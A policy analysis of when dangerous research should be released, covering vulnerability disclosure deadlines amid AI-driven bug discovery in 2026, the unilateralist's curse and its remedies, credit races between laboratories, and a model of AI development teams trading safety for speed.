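By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws that Google Project Zero counted under its deadline. One vendor became 40 per cent faster at responding over seven years. These figures come from Project Zero itself and have no comparison group, so vendors may have improved for other reasons. Some vendors also put Google's reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other bugs.

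*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers better evidence. It found that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study measured the effect of disclosure rather than the threat of it, but a vendor that patches faster after publication also has reason to patch before a disclosure deadline.

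Publishing working attack code before a patch exists seems to help attackers more than defenders. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports a study of 473 exploited flaws, in which such publication gave criminals a head start and made companies feel no more urgency to fix the problem. Because the sample contains only exploited flaws, it cannot show how often such publication does no harm.

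A fast patch can also be a bad one. Project Zero's Tim Willis admitted in 2020 that vendors were often "papering over the cracks" and that pressure for speed might make this worse, according to SC Magazine UK's *Google's Project Zero changes disclosure policy; Infosec community debates the need*. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, was paying for the same bugs more than once. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) describes how the initiative cut its usual 120-day deadline to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left behind by a failed patch.

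Even a good patch protects users only after they install it. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that when a flaw affects several companies' products, the last company's patch typically comes between 35 days and more than a year after the first. There is therefore better evidence that deadlines make vendors faster than that they make users safer.

### Too many bugs to fix

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for the year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

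Patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November lists 5,087 flaws that the company had reported to 680 open-source projects. The company knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it and some reports were recent. But according to a security company's study described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), Anthropic's programme found roughly 25 verified flaws a day during about nine weeks in the spring, while maintainers visibly repaired 1.5 a day.

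The main shortage is of people who can assess vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, said in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, went from about nine reports a month in 2025 to as many as 70. People had to read every report, but just over 400 in a year led to 43 published vulnerabilities, according to OpenSSL's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*.

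Large companies can hire extra people to patch software, but volunteer projects usually can't. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Patching in a hurry is also risky. Rushed patches are a suspected cause of outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which all happened within about a week in November.

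Only a small and steady share of new flaws need urgent action, according to a June forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams (*Help Net Security's AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000 (2026)*). This makes the total less alarming, but a steady share of a much larger total still means more urgent work, and the year's total has far exceeded the 66,000 that FIRST expected.

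AI has also made secrecy less useful. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experts days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Attackers who once lacked the skill to use a patch this way can now do so.

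Project Zero responded in November by dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not the bug has been fixed, and will cut that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. OpenAI, by contrast, left its timelines open-ended by default in June 2025 (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

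Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up". McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) had already found indirect evidence, in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, that even 45- and 60-day deadlines might not be practical.

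Project Zero is probably right that keeping a bug secret protects users less than it used to, because attackers are more likely to find it anyway. But publication makes attacks less likely to succeed only if somebody produces a fix or another defence. It seems hard to defend giving the same 30 days to a company that can afford to assign more engineers and to a project with two exhausted volunteers. Anthropic's promise to report bugs only as fast as maintainers can handle them is more realistic, although it leaves known flaws unreported while attackers may be finding them.

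### A bug, a virus and an AI model

The same questions give different answers for a flaw in common software, a method for making a virus spread more easily, and a general AI capability:

| | Software flaw | Virus method | General AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often | Seldom, outside expert groups | Some states might; most criminals would not |
| Who could use it? | Many people, given attack code | Few, since it takes a laboratory and training | Almost anyone, given an easy tool |
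| Who would work on a fix? | The vendor | Vaccine makers and health agencies | Depends on the misuse |
| Does a good fix exist? | Usually | For some viruses | For some misuses |
| How fast does it spread? | Days to more than a year | Months or years | Quickly in software, slowly in social habits |

There is a good case for publishing the software flaw after a delay, provided someone can write the patch. Few people could use the virus method, which is a reason to publish it, but the possible damage is enormous and there may be no vaccine. Unless the details would clearly improve monitoring, this supports the biosecurity board's first advice on the bird flu papers, which was to publish only the conclusions.

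A general AI capability can favour defenders in some uses and attackers in others. A model that finds bugs can help a vendor fix them. A model that imitates voices lets criminals exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can remove. By 2019, criminals had already used such a model to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Attackers can choose whichever use has the weakest defences, so showing that defenders have the advantage in one area is not enough to justify releasing the whole model.

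### Whether AI borrowed the wrong norms

Shevlane and Dafoe claim that AI researchers borrowed the argument for openness from computer security, although the conditions that support it there may not hold in AI. Their evidence comes mainly from the 2019 debate over text-generating models. OpenAI described its partial release of one model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A student who had helped replicate the model criticised the long delay, noting that software researchers often wait only about a month. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, argued that attackers could build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

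This shows that people borrowed the arguments, but a few teams in one dispute cannot show where the whole field got its norms. Those norms are at least as likely to have come from academic habit, since scientists share papers and code for reasons unrelated to security.

The charge that Grover's developers did not check whether a defence existed is also only partly fair. They built and tested a detector, and found that the articles it missed were harder to detect afterwards unless it could train on many new examples. They did not examine whether anyone could deploy it widely. The broader warning still holds, and it now applies to computer security too, where it has become doubtful that many projects will release a patch within weeks.

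The main argument against secrecy is that it slows defenders and hides errors. Google Project Zero argues that withholding the details of a vulnerability mainly keeps defenders ignorant, because attackers will take a patch apart to learn what it fixed, while most defenders lack the resources to do so. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic at first required partners with early access to Mythos to keep their findings inside the programme, then let them share with outsiders in May 2026. Secrecy about graphite in 1940 also left British physicists misinformed.

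Sharing results privately partly addresses this. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse are sometimes large technology companies, which could discover the result themselves. Private sharing works less well when the useful defender is someone nobody thought to invite, or when the withheld result contains a mistake that its holders have no reason to look for. Shevlane and Dafoe also accept that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, which they need to hold the laboratories to account.

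## Why independent decisions lead to too much release

Anyone who weighs the harm of publishing a result against the harm of withholding it has to guess most of the numbers. Careful people can therefore reach opposite answers from the same evidence, as members of the American biosecurity board did over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. The board could settle its disagreement by voting, but laboratories that hold the same result separately usually have no vote. Any one of them can publish, so the result comes out if the most optimistic laboratory thinks it should.

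When any one of several people, laboratories or governments can act alone, a harmful act is more likely than if only one of them decided, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could lower the world's temperature by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, which changes the climate for everyone.

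### A model of honest mistakes

Suppose each of N agents can release the same result. The true value of releasing it is V, which is positive if release would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V, but each agent has an estimate, which equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s, which measures how far off a typical estimate is. Every agent wants what is best for everyone and releases the result if their estimate is positive.

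If V is negative, an agent stays silent unless an error pushes the estimate above zero. The chance of staying silent is Φ(−V/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The result stays unreleased only if all N agents stay silent, so the chance of release is:

P(release) = 1 − Φ(−V/s)^N

If V = −1 and s = 1, the harm is as large as a typical error. Φ(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent wrongly releases the result about 16 per cent of the time. Five agents all stay silent with probability 0.841^5, or about 0.42, so at least one releases it 58 per cent of the time. With ten agents, this rises to 82 per cent. These percentages and the unsourced figures below are new calculations from the formula.

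Only the ratio of V to s matters. If the harm is three times a typical error, even ten agents release the result only about 1 per cent of the time. The curse therefore has little effect on obviously terrible results and a large effect on those whose harm is about as big as people's errors in judging it. It can still be a serious problem for possible catastrophes, because their harm can be very hard to judge, which makes s large too. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the risk of wrongful release approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the result is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

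The agents in this model estimate the value of release without bias. Their errors average zero, so the average of many estimates would be close to the truth. But the highest estimate determines whether release happens, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

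Having many deciders also makes beneficial releases more likely. If a release is worth +1, a single agent wrongly withholds it about 16 per cent of the time, while ten agents almost never all do, because only one of them has to judge it worthwhile. A remedy should reduce wrongful releases without preventing too many beneficial ones.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent who could act alone should first give weight to the others' judgement. In their formal version, agents who act for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group is no longer expected to release too much. They describe several ways to do this.

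The obvious remedy is for agents to share their data and reasons, which may reveal the mistake behind the most optimistic estimate. But they may not know who else has the result, and a laboratory that describes its dangerous finding to nine others to consult them may give nine more laboratories the ability to publish it. Talking doesn't always produce agreement either, as the biosecurity board found.

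Agents who cannot talk can still reason about one another. An agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else releases the result. She should therefore suppose that all the others have considered the result and decided against releasing it, and ask whether she would still favour release. Sensible bidders in auctions reason similarly and bid less than they think the object is worth, because winning would suggest they had overestimated it.

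In the model, this means acting only on an estimate well above zero. Suppose each of ten agents releases a result only if their estimate exceeds about 1.12. When V is −1, an agent releases the result only if their error exceeds 2.12, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten releases it falls back to about 16 per cent. When V is +1, at least one of them still releases it over 99 per cent of the time. The group is then about as likely to release the harmful result as a single agent who acts on any estimate above zero, and much less likely to miss the good one.

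The threshold of 1.12 makes ten agents as likely to release a result as one agent, but only for a single value of V. Bostrom and colleagues instead look for the threshold that gives the best average outcome over all possible values of V. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The same method gives about 1.5 for ten. At that threshold, the chance that at least one of the ten agents releases a result is 6 per cent if the result is worth −1, and between 97 and 98 per cent if it is worth +1.

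Both calculations depend on how many others hold the result, which a laboratory rarely knows. An agent who is the only one with the result, but believes nine others have it and so applies the threshold of 1.12, will miss more than half of the releases worth +1. The norm also has to be widely shared, and the people who most need to follow it are the ones most convinced that release is a good idea. If one agent in ten adopts the threshold and the other nine follow their own estimates, the risk of releasing the harmful result only falls from 82 per cent to 79.

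### Letting someone else decide

Agents can also keep their own opinion about a release but leave the decision to others. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". To show how simple the rule can be, they suggest letting the tallest agent decide, though they don't expect anyone to adopt this. It would remove the curse because only one agent's errors would count. The table shows the model's results for five agents under different rules, again with s = 1.

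| Rule for five agents | How often a release worth −1 happens | How often a release worth +1 happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | About 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging the agents' judgements works best because it uses all the information, but agents must put comparable numbers on their judgements and report them honestly. A majority vote works nearly as well and is much easier to hold. Where no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent imagine one, and act only if a majority of those able to release the result would probably agree. This helps even when agents guess badly, as long as the most optimistic ones realise they are unusually optimistic.

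Existing laws and customs can also limit excessive release. The paper's examples are the journal editors' joint statement after the anthrax letters and the recombinant DNA pause of 1974. National law is limited because release then depends on the most permissive country instead of the most optimistic laboratory. The horsepox work, for instance, went ahead in Canada, where American rules did not apply.

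Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those who hold the result can vote, everyone else whom the release would affect is left out. This may also tilt the vote towards release, since some people never developed the ability to produce the result because they thought it dangerous. But someone who intends to publish whatever the outcome of the vote has a weak claim to take part. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. For dangerous research, there is a good case for including at least some people who chose not to do the work, because those in the laboratories that finished an experiment thought it worth doing.

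### When anyone can block

The last row of the table shows the reverse of the curse. If every agent must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, so adding agents makes it more likely that someone blocks a good release. With ten agents, a release worth +1 goes ahead only 18 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest judgement that a resolution would do harm.

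The remedy is also reversed. An agent with a veto should assume that everyone else approves, ask whether its objection still seems strong enough to justify a veto, and let doubtful cases through.

Suppose a review system lets a funder, a university, a journal and an export office each block a paper. Every extra office makes a harmful publication less likely, but also makes it more likely that a useful one never appears. If a laboratory outside the system has the same result, the rules can block careful researchers who submit to review while doing nothing to stop the least careful one. A single body that decides by majority avoids multiple vetoes, but it still has to cover everyone who has the result.

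### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents' errors are independent. Scientists in one field read the same papers and often overlook the same things. If half the variance of each agent's error is common to all ten, the risk of releasing the harmful result is about 54 per cent instead of 82. If all ten make exactly the same error, the risk is no higher than with one agent.

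Correlation between people's judgments reduces the curse, but it also makes voting less useful, because members who share a mistake will vote for it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement looks like overwhelming support but is little more informative than one opinion. A reliable vote therefore requires members who think independently, and pressure to conform could destroy that independence. The commenter advises people to form their own opinions but act together.

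The errors may also be biased, because researchers who have spent years on a result probably tend to overestimate its benefits. This bias raises the risk of releasing too much even when only one person decides, and allowing for the other agents will not remove it.

The assumption that everyone shares the same values is stronger than it seems. Bostrom and colleagues cite *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb as a possible example of the curse, since the few governments that knew the secret had all decided to keep it. But the editors and the governments judged publication by different values. The editors thought nuclear secrecy was itself a harm, while the governments were protecting a military advantage. Even in the paper's clearest example of a bad outcome, the release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin acted partly because he wanted to hunt.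 When people want different things, disagreement is much weaker evidence that one of them has made a mistake, and deferring to the majority means giving up one's own aims rather than correcting an error.

Agents also usually differ in how good their information is. In the model, an agent whose typical error is twice the baseline wrongly releases the result 31 per cent of the time, and one whose typical error is half the baseline does so 2 per cent of the time. A laboratory that releases a result when others would not is therefore more likely to be one that judges badly. But sometimes the outlier knows more. A vote among nuclear physicists in 1935 would probably have gone against Leo Szilard, who had thought harder about chain reactions than most of them. Agents can distinguish these cases only by exchanging reasons, so a vote without discussion leaves out useful information.

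The model also assumes that everyone decides once. In practice, an agent who decides against release can reconsider later, whereas publication can't be undone. If five agents each consider the question twice, with independent errors each time, the risk is the same as with ten agents who consider it once. A decision to stay silent can last only until circumstances change. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might allow a bomb and at first resolved to tell nobody, but he changed his mind and told colleagues when war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues overstate his role when they say this triggered the British bomb project, since George Thomson had already decided that spring to warn the British government.

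Time can also help, because a laboratory that knows nine others have had a result for years without releasing it has some evidence that they thought release unwise. It learns much less if it doesn't know whether they have the result or why they are quiet. In 1939, for example, Joliot-Curie's team took the Americans' silence to mean that they had dropped the idea of secrecy. The curse is also milder when a release can be withdrawn, though people may still waste effort undoing one another's decisions.

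### Where other safeguards already exist

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in most of life. In his example, a researcher using a computer to search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Armstrong argues that the researcher should pass it on because later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. This holds even though many competitors are running similar searches and the researcher may be the most optimistic of them. Similarly, most people think any given entrepreneur's idea is worthless, and they are usually right, but society benefits when some entrepreneurs try.

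In all these examples, others can still stop what the optimist starts. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where nobody can stop the optimist's action, and he names small chances of disaster, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He worries about flu experiments that make a virus more dangerous because researchers defended them with ordinary safety reviews, which were not designed for very rare and very large harms. There is also little data on such harms, so people rely on theories that give widely different answers, which means a large s in the model.

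He also thinks large technology companies should be more careful than small ones. A large company can give a new product to a huge number of people at once, and governments may find a popular product hard to regulate afterwards. Company size is a sensible guide to who should worry most, but less so for products that strangers can copy, which may spread just as widely from a small company.

Publishing dangerous research is closer to Armstrong's description of where the curse matters than to his drug example, because published methods cannot be withdrawn at a later stage. Research often goes through several stages before publication, such as grant review and peer review, but these only help if the reviewers look for misuse and the author cannot take the work elsewhere.

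### Whether rational agents escape

Agents in the basic model act on their own estimates and ignore what they could infer from their position. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that this is irrational, and that people who discuss the curse often forget how much depends on this assumption. The argument adapts a theory of jury voting by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

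In a simple version, three scientists each form an impression of whether a paper should appear, and each impression is right 75 per cent of the time. Before they form these impressions, publication is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose each plans to publish if their own impression is favourable, and one scientist's is. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which they do only if their impressions are unfavourable. One of those impressions cancels hers out, and the other leaves only a 25 per cent chance that publication is good. She should therefore stay silent, so the plan is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no agent has reason to depart from).

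But universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a scientist learns nothing from their silence and should trust her own impression again. Instead, each scientist should publish only some of the time when her impression is favourable. With 15 scientists who regard both kinds of mistake as equally bad, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* finds that each should publish in about 15 per cent of such cases.

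With these numbers, this lowers the chance that the harmful paper appears to about 43 per cent, from 99 per cent if everyone followed their own impression. A beneficial paper fails to appear about 18 per cent of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes the risk of harmful publication, which settles at about 42 per cent. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The post calls its rational agents "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

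The agents have to randomise because their impressions can only be favourable or unfavourable. If they could tell a strong impression from a weak one, they could wait for a strong one, as in the threshold rule. A laboratory seems more likely to ask for stronger reasons before publishing than to decide by a weighted coin toss.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) had already shown that such caution can be stable. The agents in its model have the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. If they all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone. Roughly, one agent's change has the same effect as everyone making a fraction of that change, which cannot improve on the best shared strategy.

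Agents who reason in this way are following one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues proposed. The 2016 paper treats this remedy as mostly unrealistic, because people lack the computing power and can rarely put the values at stake on a single scale. The disagreement is about how people behave when they could act alone.

### What experiments have found

Evidence from auctions and juries is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms seemed to allow for the winner's curse very well. In a mock-jury experiment it also cites, individuals partly reasoned in the counterintuitive way the theory requires, but the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well.

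Other results are less encouraging. In a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, buyers made offers to sellers who knew more than they did about what was for sale. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the results with several theories. In the version where neglecting the seller's knowledge would lead a buyer to offer too much, the average bid was 3.78, while a buyer who reasoned fully would have bid about 3. Where the same neglect would lead a buyer to offer too little, the average was 0.74 instead of about 1. In a third version, where the neglect made no difference, buyers bid 2.03 on average, almost exactly the right amount. So buyers could do the arithmetic but did not work out what the seller's decision would reveal. An agent facing the unilateralist's curse has to make the same kind of inference from other people's decisions.

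Few studies have tested the curse directly. The main one, *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), reports eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games. In every experiment, any one member of a group could impose an event on everyone, and all members had the same goal but different information.

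People often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also sometimes held back when the event looked worthwhile, because they did not want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed the event too often. But the fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

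A simulation of one of the games, described in Baldava's *Unilateralist*, helps to explain the pattern. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless someone insists on B. Each player gets a private hint with a stated chance of being right, between 51 and 100 per cent. In Baldava's approximation of the data, players with little at stake required about 76 per cent confidence to insist on B in a group of three and 77 per cent in a group of 40, while the best threshold rises from about 75 to 96 per cent. Players were therefore about cautious enough in the small group but hardly more cautious in the large one. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the confidence they required by about four percentage points.

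These are fitted curves from a course project, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the pattern agrees with Lewis and colleagues' results, and suggests that reducing the number of people who can release a result may work better than explaining the mathematics to them. In the basic model, going from ten possible releasers to five cuts the risk from 82 per cent to 58. However, scenarios and small prizes are poor substitutes for a real decision about a dangerous paper, where a scientist has a career at stake as well as a view about the public good.

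### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record favors acting without permission. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The post says that loyalty, punishment and fear of standing out already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but says that those dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

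The post's examples support its argument less than they appear to. Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose values they rejected, not people who shared their goals and honestly disagreed about how to act. Other doctors could test hand-washing and give it up if it failed. The post also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. He is famous for holding back, so his example does little to support acting sooner. The claim about weapons does not fit the record in nuclear physics and biology either. McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium without realising that it mattered for fission, while the editors of *The Progressive* and the scientists who made horsepox believed that publication would do good.

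The historical objection still has force, and Bostrom and colleagues concede much of it. They say it is far from clear that people would have been better off if everyone had always followed their principle, since much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. They were blunter in the 2013 version, which included an example they left out in 2016. They admitted there that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing" for their argument.

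The 2013 paper offers several explanations. People may remember the rebels who were right and forget those who were wrong. Past societies may also have been lucky, and the paper compares the record to one long bet on science that happened to succeed. Its most useful suggestion is that earlier scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse partly corrected that bias.

Suppose that, in the model, ordinary timidity already makes ten agents require an estimate of at least 1.12 before releasing a result. The curse is then no worse than one agent's errors, and no correction is needed. If the agents raise that threshold by another 1.12 to follow the principle, the chance of releasing a result worth −1 falls below 1 per cent, but about a third of the releases of results worth +1 no longer happen.

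So the principle helps only where people are not already too reluctant to act. Bostrom and colleagues think science has changed enough to meet this condition, since scientists now win prizes for being original and being first. That is plausible for publication, where researchers are under heavy pressure to release results, but less plausible for reporting misconduct, where the person who speaks out usually has reason to fear their colleagues and employer.

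Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, is a difficult case because most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. The 2013 paper adds a related worry that the principle could help already powerful groups stick together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving, and society is better off if they leave whenever they like.

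Involving outsiders makes it harder for a small group to withhold information for its own benefit. But Bostrom and colleagues note that outsiders cannot judge a secret result properly without seeing it, and showing it to them may amount to releasing it. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA work in Cambridge in 1976 did not have this problem, because the methods were already public. A panel reviewing unpublished pathogen research would have to be small and sworn to secrecy, which would make it less representative of the public it was meant to protect.

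## When restraint holds among researchers who compete

In the unilateralist's curse, the laboratories all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Researchers also want credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first. A laboratory may therefore publish a result it considers harmful if it expects a rival to publish the same result next month.

### The credit race as a game

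Suppose two laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each decides whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. C is the value of the credit, which a laboratory gets in full if it publishes alone and splits equally if both publish. H is the harm each laboratory suffers, or cares about, if either publishes. The table shows the first laboratory's payoffs, and the second's are symmetric.

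| First laboratory | Second laboratory | Payoff to the first | If C = 4, H = 3 | If C = 2, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes | Holds back | C − H | 1 | −1 |
| Holds back | Publishes | −H | −3 | −3 |
| Publishes | Publishes | C/2 − H | −1 | −2 |

When C is 4, a laboratory does better by publishing whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −3 if the rival publishes. So both laboratories publish and get −1, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here when C is between H and 2H. If C is above 2H, both laboratories do better when both publish than when both hold back. The rest of the world may still suffer badly, because H includes only the harm that the laboratories care about.

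When C is 2, a laboratory that expects its rival to stay silent should stay silent too, since publishing would leave it with −1 instead of 0. If it expects the rival to publish, it should publish as well. Mutual silence and mutual publication are therefore both stable. This is called an assurance game, and it arises whenever C is smaller than H.

If q is the chance that the rival stays silent, silence is the better choice when q is greater than C/(2H − C). With C = 2 and H = 3, a laboratory has to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will stay silent. If the harm, H, rises to 10, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. With more rivals, it is harder to be confident that all of them will stay silent. A laboratory that is 90 per cent confident in each of ten rivals, and thinks they decide independently, can be only 35 per cent confident in all ten.

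In 1939 Joliot-Curie insisted that any agreement on fission include every capable laboratory, as someone in an assurance game would. But his team also worried about losing funding if a rival published first, which suggests that they may have valued the credit more than avoiding the harm. Outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart, because a laboratory that means to publish anyway has a strong reason to claim that it would hold back if the others did.

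Laboratories that expect to deal with each other again can punish a rival that publishes, for instance by refusing to share data. This works poorly for a single very valuable result, because the rival may gain more from publishing it than it loses later, and punishment does not make the result secret again.

### The least careful holder

A secret can also get out because someone guards it badly. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that it is sometimes only the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link rule:

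X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ is the first holder's care, and X is how safe the secret is. If four laboratories guard a result at level 9 and a fifth guards it at level 2, the secret's safety is level 2. The four careful laboratories gain nothing by improving their own locks, and would do more good by paying for better locks at the fifth. If all five are at level 3, none of them gains by moving to level 4 alone, so a group can stay at a low level even when everyone would prefer a higher one.

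Hirshleifer contrasted the weakest-link rule with a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. The search for a vaccine or a software fix often follows the best-shot rule, because one success may be enough. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how far people leave the work to others. As theory predicted, they did so least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This result is encouraging for keeping secrets but less so for finding defences, since each possible defender can wait for another to do the work. However, the players moved in turn, so later players could see earlier choices, while laboratories usually cannot see how careful their rivals are.

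Uncertainty about other people's costs makes the problem harder. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analysed the weakest-link rule when each participant knows only their own cost of contributing. They found several possible equilibria, and even the best was inefficient.

The weakest-link rule probably understates how hard it is to keep a secret. If five equally careful holders each have a 10 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 41 per cent. Adding holders therefore raises the risk even if the newcomers are as careful as everyone else.

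### Racing against rivals

Competitors can also save time by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this for teams racing to create the first powerful AI, and said the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

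Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

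Caution therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Caution increases with μ, because when μ is large, winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for a few values.

| Teams and conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
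|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Five teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

More competitors usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams are racing, so adding teams lowers the risk of disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

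In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind. Public capabilities can still be safer than private ones, where each team knows only its own, if skill matters little (low μ) and the teams are not very hostile (low e). With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private.

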